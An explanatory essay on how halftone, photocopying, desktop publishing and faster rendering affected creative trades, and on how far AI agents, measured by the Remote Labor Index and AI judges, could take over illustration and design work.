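Earlier machines eliminated some creative jobs and helped increase the number of others. In the 1890s, halftone printing, a photographic way of reproducing pictures, ended most commercial wood engraving in the United States. Around 1960, photocopiers replaced nearly all the women who traced animators' drawings at Disney. Desktop publishing software replaced most of the typesetters' work from 1985 on, but the number of US graphic designers almost tripled over the next two decades. In computer animation, studios used faster machines to make more elaborate frames instead of finishing sooner. Historians and trade analysts recorded jobs, firms and prices in these trades but seldom hours, so we have to infer most changes in total hours.

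### Wood engravers and the halftone

Before halftone, a magazine couldn't print an illustrator's drawing directly. A wood engraver first had to carve it into a boxwood block, cutting away whatever should stay white and turning grey tones into fine lines and dots. The block was as high as the metal type, so one press could print the picture and the text together. *The Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine* (Wagner, 1995) reports that engravers reproduced other people's work and seldom drew the original. Men usually trained as apprentices for four to seven years. About 400 wood engravers worked in the United States in 1870, and their number then grew rapidly.

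Photography helped engravers at first. Someone used to copy each drawing onto the block by hand, but inventors patented photographic ways of doing this in 1857 and 1859. Once the method had spread, engravers could keep the original beside them as a guide and reproduce any kind of picture, including oil paintings. From 1877, a new school of engravers imitated brush strokes and grey tones with marks so fine that some of their prints hardly look like engravings. The engraving itself thus became more elaborate after photography took over the copying.

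Halftone replaced the engraver's carving with a photographic process. A camera photographs the picture through a screen that breaks it into tiny dots, and acid etches the dots into a metal plate. Photographic blocks did in hours what the best engravers needed many days to do, according to *The Future of Wood-Engraving*, an 1898 article in the art magazine The Studio. Wagner reports that in 1893 a magazine could buy a halftone for less than $20, while a full-page wood engraving cost $300. The pictures may have differed in size, but that probably doesn't explain a fifteenfold difference in price.

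Wagner's account also allows a rough guess at the hours per picture. When *Harper's Weekly* needed a large picture in a hurry, its staff split the block into eight or more pieces, and a different engraver worked on each one overnight. If eight engravers worked ten hours each, the picture took 80 hours of engraving. Illustrators drew these pictures in a coarse style that was quick to engrave. In book illustration, an engraver often spent half a day just planning the lines for an important subject.

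Magazines switched to halftone suddenly, during a price war in the early 1890s, although inventors had been working on the process for years. In an 1893 interview, *Engraving for Magazines*, the art director of the *Century* still described wood and halftone as the two main ways to engrave a picture. By 1894, Harper's had let about half of its engravers go, and scores of others around the country lost their jobs. The United States still had 145 wood engraving firms in 1900, but they had much less work, mainly for advertisements and catalogues. We can't calculate a percentage decline because Wagner counts people for 1870 but firms for 1900.

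The wood engraving trade collapsed in Britain too. COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes* describes firms going bankrupt and quotes the social researcher Charles Booth as saying that "no other occupation has suffered more" from new inventions. When the engraver Clemence Housman lost her job, her firm owed her £100 in wages.

Halftones were cheaper than engravings but not clearly better. Stopping Time Art's *Wood Engraving Versus Metal Engraving* argues that engravings could show a greater variety of tones than halftones in the 1880s, and that the real issue was cost. Readers complained that halftones looked dull and grey. But the public and the artists also wanted pictures faithful to the original, and halftone was an improvement in that respect because a camera leaves less room for an engraver's own interpretation.

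Early halftone plates needed reworking by hand, which gave some engravers a new job. Hiram Merrill, who had engraved for Harper's, learned to burnish the darkest areas of a plate and cut out the white ones. He found the work dull, though a trade annual named him one of the best in the country.

Reworking halftone plates could have replaced the lost hours of engraving only if magazines had ordered far more pictures. The $300 that bought one engraving could buy 15 halftones. If magazines had kept spending the same amount, each plate would have needed more than five hours of reworking to make up for an 80-hour engraving. But magazines in a price war had good reason to spend less.

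### Disney's inkers and the photocopier

Hand-drawn animation also had a copying stage. Animators drew on paper, inkers traced each drawing onto a transparent sheet called a cel, and painters coloured the back of the cel. According to Zohn's *Coloring the Kingdom* (2010), as many as 100 young women inked and painted Disney's early features.

Suppose an 80-minute film runs at 24 frames a second and needs one new drawing for every two frames. A character who is on screen throughout then needs 57,600 drawings. If each takes ten minutes to trace (an invented figure), inking that character takes 9,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

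Disney adapted Xerox machines to copy the animators' drawings straight onto the cels. *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961) was the first feature to use the process throughout, partly because the film required so many spotted dogs, according to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians*. The animators were delighted, because their own lines would finally appear on screen instead of an inker's tracing.

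Disney laid off all but two or three of its inkers, a former colleague recalls in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes*. The studio offered the others places on the Xerox crew, and a few who had painted before could go back to painting. Some went to WED, the company that designed Disney's theme parks. Joyce Carlson, an inker, turned down painting because it "just wasn't my cup of tea". In Cartoon Research's *In Her Own Words*, she says an inker could always find work with outside ink and paint services, which had long sought out Disney's staff. But other studios were also adopting photocopying, so that work can't have been secure for long.

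Accounts of these layoffs don't include the time it took to photocopy a cel, so we can only guess how many hours the studio saved. Some handwork also remained. Smithsonian Magazine's *How One Hundred and One Dalmatians Saved Disney* notes that a few inkers still made small corrections to the drawings before copying, and painters coloured every cel by hand.

The machine also made it easy to add more dogs. According to *The Advent of Xerography* (2015), viewers counted about 150 puppies in the final scene, although the story has only 99, and the extra ones are probably there because they were so easy to photocopy. Each extra puppy on a cel still needed paint, so the extra painting may have offset some of the time saved on inking.

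The film's copied lines were thicker than hand-inked ones and often uneven, a problem Disney didn't fix until *The Rescuers* (1977), and at first the machine could copy only in black. The historians at Animation Obsessive think Disney's films lost something when the machine replaced the inkers. They also say that cutting costs was a main reason for the change, and that the failure of *Sleeping Beauty* almost ended the animation division. Cheaper films may therefore have saved the jobs of animators and painters, although nobody knows whether Disney would have closed the division.

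Painting by hand lasted about three more decades. Disney and Pixar developed CAPS, a system that let artists colour and assemble drawings on a computer. Disney Detail reports that Disney first used it for the final scene of *The Little Mermaid*, then for all of *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990). An inker who had switched to painting in 1961 at age 30 would have been close to retirement by then.

### Typesetters and graphic designers

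Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer drew a plan for each page and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who set the text and pasted up the page. If she wanted changes, she marked them on the page and sent it back. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) explains that software let designers revise a page on screen themselves, which made it worthwhile for them to produce the finished page too. The software automated part of typesetting and moved the rest to graphic designers.

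The main programs were PageMaker (1985), Illustrator (1986), QuarkXPress (1987) and Photoshop (1990), according to *Graphic Design a Recession Proof Industry*, an article on the trade website WhatTheyThink. The best source for the change in jobs is another article on the same site, *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, which draws on US government data. Prepress shops in the table are firms that set type and prepared pages and plates for printers.

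| People working in the US | 1987 | About 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Prepress shops | 70,000 | 25,000 |
| Graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 |
| Freelance designers | 4,000 | 90,000 |

Prepress shops lost 64% of their jobs, while the number of designers rose from 56,000 to 163,000, a factor of 2.9 and slightly less than the article's "more than three times". The combined total for prepress and design rose 49%, from 126,000 to 188,000, while the US workforce was also growing.

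The figures for designers are rough. The government had no separate category for graphic design in 1987, and many people in the broader category called themselves illustrators. Freelancers account for 80% of the growth, and some of them may have had little work. But even if freelancers worked half as many hours as employees in both years, total hours in design would have more than doubled.

Employment in commercial printing also grew for a while, from roughly 600,000 people in 1987 to a peak of almost 830,000 in mid-1998, more than a decade after PageMaker. It then fell below 600,000. The article attributes the fall to desktop publishing and the wider computer revolution, and argues that people exaggerate the role of the internet. The timing makes me doubt this explanation, since printing was still growing for most of the years in which designers adopted the software.

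Bessen, who wrote one of the early desktop publishing programs, says in Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, desktop publishers lay out pages on a computer and often copyedit or write as well. Neither source gives the number of typesetters who made the switch.

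Typesetters who retrained as desktop publishers entered an occupation that later shrank. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* gives 29,910 desktop publishers in the United States. Singulariki's *Graphic Designers vs Desktop Publishers*, a web page that republishes official figures, now gives about 4,000, which is 87% fewer. The same page gives 214,260 graphic designers, while Data USA's *Graphic designers* gives 278,467 for 2024. The typesetters had learned to use the new machine, but mostly for a task that designers could do themselves.

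Bessen finds a similar pattern across US occupations from 1980 to 2013. At an average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew about 1.7% a year faster than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers heavily, as happened to typesetters when designers bought computers. Subtracting these losses leaves a gain of about 0.45% a year. These are statistical associations, and computers may also have spread faster in occupations that were already growing.

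Computer use was also associated with larger pay gaps within an occupation. Bessen attributes this to new skills being costly to learn, so that only some workers acquire them. The number of graphic designers can therefore rise while many of them see little benefit.

### Faster computers, fuller frames

In computer animation, rendering is the calculation of each frame from a description of its objects, materials and lights. Blinn's law, named after the computer graphics pioneer Jim Blinn, states that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant". The textbook Physically Based Rendering gives two reasons. A studio's deadline and fixed number of computers limit the time available for each frame. Artists also always want to make pictures beyond what their computers can manage, so they use any extra speed for more complex scenes and better lighting.

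In 1986, a computer that had cost about $280,000 at its launch took seven hours to render a 256-by-256-pixel image of two spheres with realistically simulated light. By 2001, the software developer Marcos Fajardo could show detailed scenes with realistic lighting that took tens of minutes to render. Film studios soon adopted such methods and filled their frames with hair, smoke and reflections.

People often illustrate Blinn's law with two unverified rendering times: about two hours a frame for Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995) and 15 hours for *Cars* (2006). If these figures are right, rendering time rose more than sevenfold, whereas the law says it should stay constant. The comparison also means little unless we know how many processors worked on each frame.

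The rendering time for a single film can be given as minutes or months per frame, depending on whether it measures elapsed time or total processor time. In No Film School's *What We Can Learn from Pixar's 24,000-Core Supercomputer*, Pixar's Peter Collingridge says that *Monsters University* (2013) took two years to render on 2,000 machines with 24,000 cores. A film of about 100 minutes has about 144,000 frames, so the system finished one roughly every seven minutes. If all the cores worked on the film continuously, each frame used about 2,900 core-hours, or four months on a single core. This second figure is an upper limit, because the studio also renders other films on the same machines.

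These are all machine hours, and a computer can work on a frame while the artists sleep, so the law doesn't show that artists' hours stayed constant. Katzenberg's 500 artists and five years suggest how much labour a big animated film used to need, but there is no matching figure for earlier or later films. Counting names in the credits wouldn't fill this gap, because credits list people who worked on a film for a month alongside people who spent years on it.

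Studios have sometimes used more computing time to save people time. Physically Based Rendering describes how lighting artists used to adjust technical settings to get acceptable shadows, and imitated light bouncing off walls by hand. Newer methods calculate both automatically. An artist can also design a material once and expect it to look right in other scenes, whereas before it might have looked fine in one room and wrong in the next. The textbook credits these methods with making artists more productive, but it doesn't measure the hours saved, and studios could have used them for more difficult shots.

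### Speed-ups that change how artists work

Enderton and Wexler (2011), in *The Workflow Scale*, argue that the effect of a speed-up depends on its size. They divide the time an artist waits for the computer into ranges, called workflow regimes. Within each range, the artist works in much the same way. A modest speed-up leaves her in the same range, and her scenes soon become complex enough to bring back the old wait, as Blinn's law predicts. A very large speed-up moves her into a new range, where both her efficiency and the final picture improve sharply.

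Suppose a lighting artist adjusts a lamp and has to wait 50 minutes to see the result, so she works on another shot while she waits. The studio then buys computers that are five times faster. The wait drops to ten minutes, but she still switches to another shot, and soon someone adds enough fur to the scene to bring the wait back to 50 minutes. If the wait instead fell to one second, she could watch the shadows change as she moved the lamp, and she would try things out instead of planning each test carefully.

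This second kind of change doesn't guarantee shorter hours either. Suppose she used to make 20 adjustments to a shot and each took two minutes of her own attention, or 40 minutes in total. With instant results, each might take only ten seconds, for a total of just over three minutes. But she might instead try 240 positions for the lamp and spend the same 40 minutes. Enderton and Wexler worked at NVIDIA, which sells graphics chips, and their paper is an essay about how production works, not a timed experiment.

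Their argument fits image generators fairly well. A tool that renders a picture in 20 seconds instead of several days changes the illustrator's work from painting to choosing and repairing. If a newer tool takes four seconds instead of 20, I would expect her to use the time saved to generate more candidates. But even a modest speed-up might make a difference to someone who spends longer waiting than working, as one tester of an AI design system complained of doing.

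Blinn's law may also apply less strongly to people than to computers. A studio that has bought 2,000 machines saves little by leaving them idle, so it may as well use them to improve the film. Artists cost money every week, so if an image tool frees some of their time, the studio may prefer to save the wages.

### One stage or a whole job

The outcomes depended partly on how much of a person's job the machine replaced, what buyers did with the saving, and whether the people who lost work could get the new jobs.

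| Machine | What it took over | What buyers did with the saving | Where the workers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halftone | Nearly all of a wood engraver's job | Cut the cost of each picture | Plate finishing, illustration, painting, or out of the arts |
| Xerox at Disney | Nearly all of an inker's job | Cut costs and added dogs | Xerox crew, painting, theme parks, other studios |
| Desktop publishing | Most of a typesetter's job | Ordered more design | Often desktop publishing, which later shrank |
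| Faster rendering | The work of slower computers | Made more complex frames | No comparable displacement |

One stage of a production can be somebody's whole job. Tracing was only one stage of a Disney film, and the studio still needed animators to draw and painters to colour. By Amdahl's law, a photocopier could save no more time on the whole film than tracing took, but it could do all the work of an inker, who only traced. The wood engravers of the 1870s were in a better position, because photography had taken over only the copying of the drawing and every picture still needed an engraver.

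Growing demand kept the cotton weavers Bessen studied employed because machines left them a small part of the job. Machines automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, so sales had to grow fiftyfold to keep total hours level. If machines had automated all of it, no increase in sales would have kept the weavers employed.

New orders also help only the people whose skills they require. Cheaper typesetting could create work for designers, because a café that could now afford a well-designed menu needed someone to design it. If a magazine printed twice as many halftones, it needed more drawings or photographs but hardly any more engraving. I suspect illustrators gained at the engravers' expense, although none of the figures here measure illustrators' employment.

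Designers also took over tasks that other people used to do. If a designer spent 30 hours on a brochure and a typesetter spent ten, and the designer later did the whole job in 34, the total hours per brochure fell by 15% while the designer's own hours rose by 13%. A survey of designers would then have found that the software gave them more work, even though it reduced the total labour per brochure.

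### Who got the new jobs?

New jobs in a trade don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. In 1890 Cooper Union, a New York college that had taught wood engraving to hundreds of women, replaced the course with one in pen-and-ink drawing for photographic reproduction. Students who enrolled that year learned the skill that publishers were about to need, but engravers who had just finished a seven-year apprenticeship had to learn it on their own time while looking for work.

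Some wood engravers moved into other kinds of art. Alice Barber Stephens worked as an engraver for about twenty years, then as a book and magazine illustrator for about thirty. Wagner finds that engravers with the best training in fine art often turned to painting or etching. Those with little training in fine art had to look for work outside the arts, and even some very skilled engravers never found steady work again.

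Graphic designers who lost their jobs in the recession of 1990 had an easier time, according to WhatTheyThink, because desktop publishing made it cheap to set up as a freelancer. But they already knew how to design, while typesetters had to learn a different trade. More generally, the new jobs required different skills, according to an IMF (2015) article.

Data from the Netherlands give some idea of what workers usually lose when their employer automates, though they cover the whole economy and not just creative trades. Bessen and his colleagues followed about five million workers from 2000 to 2016. Over the five years after a firm invested in automation, its workers lost an average of 11% of one year's earnings, or nearly six weeks' pay. Unemployment and other benefits offset only 13% of that loss. The average includes people who kept their jobs, so some of those who left must have lost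 much more.

### Where the comparison with image generators holds

Halftone, photocopying and desktop publishing all removed someone between the person with the idea and the finished work. Commonplace's *Photography in Engraving on Wood* describes inventors who wanted to get rid of the "costly and intermediary engraver". The illustrator, the animator and the designer kept their jobs and gained more control over the result. An art director who generates a book cover also removes someone from the process, but now it is the illustrator.

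Halftones were greyer than good engravings, and Disney's copied lines were rougher than inked ones, but buyers accepted both because they were so much cheaper. Illustrators therefore can't count on clients to reject generated pictures that look slightly worse. A slow start is also weak evidence that jobs are safe. Photographic reproduction took a long period of experiment to become cheap and reliable enough to use, but Harper's then cut half its engravers within a few years.

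As with halftone, growth in the number of pictures may bring little work to the people who used to make them. On one stock-image site, for example, total sales rose but sales of pictures made without AI fell.

### Where it breaks down

The older machines copied or arranged what somebody had already designed. A halftone camera needed a picture, a Xerox machine needed an animator's drawing, and PageMaker needed a designer to decide where the headline should go. An image generator can supply the composition, the lighting and the idea. Stephens could move from engraving other people's drawings to making her own because publishers still needed drawings. If an illustrator today gives up rendering to concentrate on ideas, her clients can get ideas from the generator too.

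Those clients may still prefer hers. Human ideas have improved the results of image generators in experiments, and a client who can't judge a composition may gladly pay someone who can. But the number of people who can earn a living that way depends on how often clients care about the difference, and we can't infer that from the history of engraving.

The older machines were also more predictable. A photocopier might drop a thin line, but it didn't add a fifth leg to a dog, so one person could check the copies quickly. Generated images need far more checking and repair, as early halftone plates did.

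Finally, people who lost work to each of the older machines could move into neighbouring trades. Engravers could become illustrators, and inkers could paint. Image generators can do some of the work of illustrators, concept artists, photographers and designers at once, so an illustrator who loses commissions has fewer trades to move into within the visual arts. She may also have to compete with people from the other three trades who are looking for work in hers.

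## Could AI take over the finishing work too?

AI can already complete some commissions without human retouching, but the best evidence covers other kinds of work as well as pictures. In a test based on 240 freelance projects, the best AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself, using other software where necessary) produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. If agents keep improving, artists may get less work selecting, repairing and assembling generated pictures. People will probably be needed for longer to check the results, because automated checks still pass a lot of work that clients would reject.

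### Whole projects, from brief to delivery

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects from professionals, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal.

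The professionals reported taking 28.9 hours per project on average. A few projects that took hundreds of hours raised that average, and the median was 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, so many of these are small jobs.

The first six agents completed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The model released that November completed 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next best models in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each completed about 21%.

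Part of the rise to 15.8% probably came from a better set-up. The 2025 agents could spend at most $30 per project on computing, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In 2026, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. An agent that spent the full $150 would cost three-quarters of the median project's price, so it could save many hours on a small job without saving much money.

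The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time in the 2025 test. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every result failed. Evaluators who each rejected 97% of the results at random would have agreed just as often. Stronger evidence is that two of the researchers rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected.

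Mazeika and colleagues also recorded what was wrong with the agents' work. Some results had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to another |

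### Why generated pictures need repair

Characters change between pictures because an image generator normally keeps no record of them and fills in details missing from the description differently each time. A reference picture narrows the possibilities, but the model may work from a compressed numerical summary of it, which can preserve a red coat and lose the number of buttons.

An agent can avoid this problem by building a 3D model and rendering every view from it, so that the windows of a house stay in the same place. In an architecture project shown by the Center for AI Safety, newer AI models produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5 did best. This method suits buildings and products better than a watercolour picture book, where matching the style from page to page took up many of the 235 hours Kawa spent on completion.

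Many tools regenerate the whole image to edit one part of it, so the parts that should stay the same can change too. Many models also edit a compressed version of the picture, and restoring it to full size can alter small details such as eyes or lettering. Software can paste the original back around the edited area, but the light may no longer match. If a client wants a lamp moved, for example, shadows all over the room have to move too.

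These accidents add up over a round of revisions. If each edit has a 10% chance of damaging something else, a picture has only a 53% chance of getting through six edits intact.

Agents can make some kinds of animation by writing computer code, which is much easier to edit. An agent can change a coat from red to blue by editing only the line that sets its colour. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can make animations and educational videos with sound this way. In another of the Center for AI Safety's examples, a flat-style advert for a tree-care company, newer models produced smoother movement that fitted the voiceover better. Code is less useful for richly painted scenes, which have few simple shapes to describe.

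Clients often need files they can edit as well as a finished picture. A designer's layered file keeps the title, the heroine and the background separate, so if a publisher moves the heroine, the background behind her may already be painted. A generated picture is usually a single flat image, so someone has to cut her out and invent the background she was hiding. Logos usually have to be vector files, which store shapes as curves and stay sharp at any size. The index's evaluator training listed flat images delivered instead of vector files as a common AI failure.

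The projects involve 72 file types, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent that can operate professional drawing and 3D software can produce many of them, which an image generator alone can't do. But the files may be bad. For the architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model without surface textures. Fable 5 did better work on a ring, but the Center for AI Safety considered the crude, rounded design of the prongs holding the stone unprofessional.

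Image tools also create extra work when they don't follow the brief. They turn a description into numbers that guide the whole picture, which is an unreliable way to specify exact positions or wording. An undated blog post from the agency Online Optimism describes using Claude with a Canva design tool and getting the wrong layout and text. Claude's reply attributed this to Canva's tool interpreting descriptions loosely, but this is one anecdote, and a chatbot's explanation of another company's software may be wrong. Exact wording was already possible in some cases in 2025, when the agent Manus made two acceptable Halloween adverts that included a discount and a coupon code.

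Long briefs give an agent more chances to fail. One interior-design project asks for three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and detailed plans for the lighting, electrics and floors. If a brief has 20 independent requirements and an agent meets each one 91% of the time, it gets the whole job right 15% of the time. At 96% per requirement, that rises to 44%. These success rates are close to the scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a modest improvement on each requirement could explain a large jump in finished projects. The O-ring model of interdependent tasks works in much the same way.

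Results from the research group Epoch AI fit this explanation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the group's own work, including graphic design, and the leading models averaged 65%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An agent can evidently do most of a job well and still leave work for a person.

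### Does the 41% apply to visual work?

According to Neurohive, 13% of the projects in the index are video and animation, 12% are 3D modelling, 11% are graphic design, 7% are architecture and 6% are product design. Together these make up 49%, or about 118 projects. The full visual share is higher, because another 10% is game development and the smaller categories include logos and interior design. Illustration is not among the seven largest categories, so the index contains at most about 15 illustration projects.

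Anthropic's table doesn't break the 41.3% down by type of project, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 completed projects in the five visual categories. That rate would be 22% if the model completed 60% of the other 122 projects, and 53% if it completed 30% of them.

The available examples don't show whether AI could take over the finishing work. In 2025, the few successes were mostly creative projects, especially audio and images such as logos and adverts. The Center for AI Safety also says digital art can take a person hours and current models minutes. But it judged that a client wouldn't accept Fable 5's ring, tree-care advert or floor plan as finished work. Fable 5.2 may do better on all three.

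The Center for AI Safety found that by mid-2026, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took humans longer. If this is also true of Fable 5.2, the projects it completed represent at least roughly 41% of the human hours in the test. The early successes were on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total price.

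### When does it save time to try an agent first?

Suppose an illustrator needs H hours to do a job by hand. She first tries an agent that succeeds with probability p, and spends t hours briefing it and checking the result. If the result is unacceptable, she throws it away and does the whole job herself. Her average time is:

t + (1 − p) × H

Trying the agent first therefore saves time if t is less than p × H. If the agent succeeds on 40% of jobs, she can spend up to 40% of the job's usual length on briefing and checking before she loses time. The table applies this to the index's median project of 11.5 hours.

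| Briefing and checking | Average total | Change from 11.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 7.1 hours | −38% |
| 2 hours | 8.9 hours | −23% |
| 4.6 hours | 11.5 hours | none |
| 6 hours | 12.9 hours | +12% |

At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, trying an agent on an 11.5-hour job would have saved her time on average only if instructing it and checking the result took less than 17 minutes. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result. That would have left her about six minutes to write the instructions, which would probably have taken longer.

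Checking an agent's work today probably takes more than 11.4 minutes. The evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and the 2025 results often had obvious ones. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as the work improves. The evaluators could also compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which an illustrator starting a new commission wouldn't have.

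A failed attempt may still be worth keeping. If the illustrator can repair it in half the time the job would take by hand, her average, including two hours of briefing and checking, is 5.5 hours per job, compared with 8.9 if she starts over. But a poor draft can also slow her down, which concept artists say happens when clients send them generated references.

This assumes that the illustrator uses the agent herself. A client could instead try the agent first and hire her only when it fails. She then loses 40% of her jobs and does the rest entirely by hand. If she used to do 100 jobs of 11.5 hours, her total falls from 1,150 hours to 690. Her task mix hardly changes, and the jobs that reach her are no cheaper than before, so she can't attract new clients with a lower price.

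### Can software check the work?

As agents become more reliable, briefing and checking take up a larger share of the remaining time. If an agent succeeds on 90% of 11.5-hour jobs and each takes two hours to brief and check, the average total is about 3.2 hours. Briefing and checking make up 63% of that, compared with 22% when the agent succeeds on 40%. Even if the agent never failed, each job would still take two hours unless someone could trust it enough to check less.

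The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The center adjusted the judge to match human decisions on earlier models, then used it to evaluate two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

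For GPT-5.5, these percentages mean that people accepted 15 projects and the judge approved 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the other 28, or 65%, were projects that people rejected. A studio that relied on the judge would send clients more bad work than good. The judge ranked models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help a developer compare models, but an art director needs to know whether a particular cover is acceptable.

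The judge failed partly because it had the same weaknesses as the agents. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a reviewer has to open the 3D file and notice that the picture can't have come from it, so a reviewer that can't use the software properly will find the picture convincing.

AI reviewers can still reduce human checking. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added in 2026 improved the agents' results, though people made the final decision. Adobe Research's *Agentic Design Review System* uses several AI agents to assess graphic designs and suggest improvements. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.834 with people's on one set of designs, and it was 76.8% accurate on another. That may be good enough to warn a designer about crowded text before she looks at a layout herself.

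Some buyers can skip the check. Suppose checking a picture takes 12 minutes and always catches a mistake, while a missed mistake takes an hour to fix. Skipping the check then saves time if fewer than one picture in five contains a mistake. Skipping it might suit a blog, where the owner can replace a picture at any time. If a mistake on a printed book cover costs as much as 500 hours of work, the check is worthwhile unless fewer than one picture in 2,500 contains a mistake.

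### Revisions, taste and responsibility

The index gives AI agents a better brief than most artists get. The professionals who supplied the projects had already finished them, and the researchers made sure each brief and its files contained everything needed. They also told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." An illustrator on an ordinary commission has to find out what the art director forgot to mention, so the test leaves out a task that may take her several hours.

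The index also leaves out client revisions. Each agent delivers its work once, and nobody asks it to make the heroine look older or go back to the first version with a different sky. The index therefore gives no direct evidence about the edits that disturb other parts of a picture. An agent could in principle ask questions and make revisions, perhaps faster than a person, but a 41.3% success rate on complete briefs doesn't measure how often it would satisfy a client who keeps changing her mind.

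Mazeika and colleagues also excluded photography, teamwork and projects that require contact with the client. Not all their exclusions make the agents look better. They left out content writing because AI could already do many writing projects.

The evaluators judged the agent's work by the standard of an ordinary commission. They excused a small flaw if the professional's version had a similar one. They also had to set aside their own preferences and think like a reasonable client. This is a sensible way to score a test, but a publisher may reject nine acceptable covers because the tenth will stand out in a bookshop. That choice depends on taste, and another publisher might choose differently.

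Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the work. If a cover copies another artist's character, the publisher needs a person or company to deal with the complaint, and may prefer to hire an illustrator who can explain where the design came from. But approving a picture takes much less time than painting one. The publisher could also give that responsibility to an art director already on its staff, which wouldn't create any work for an illustrator.
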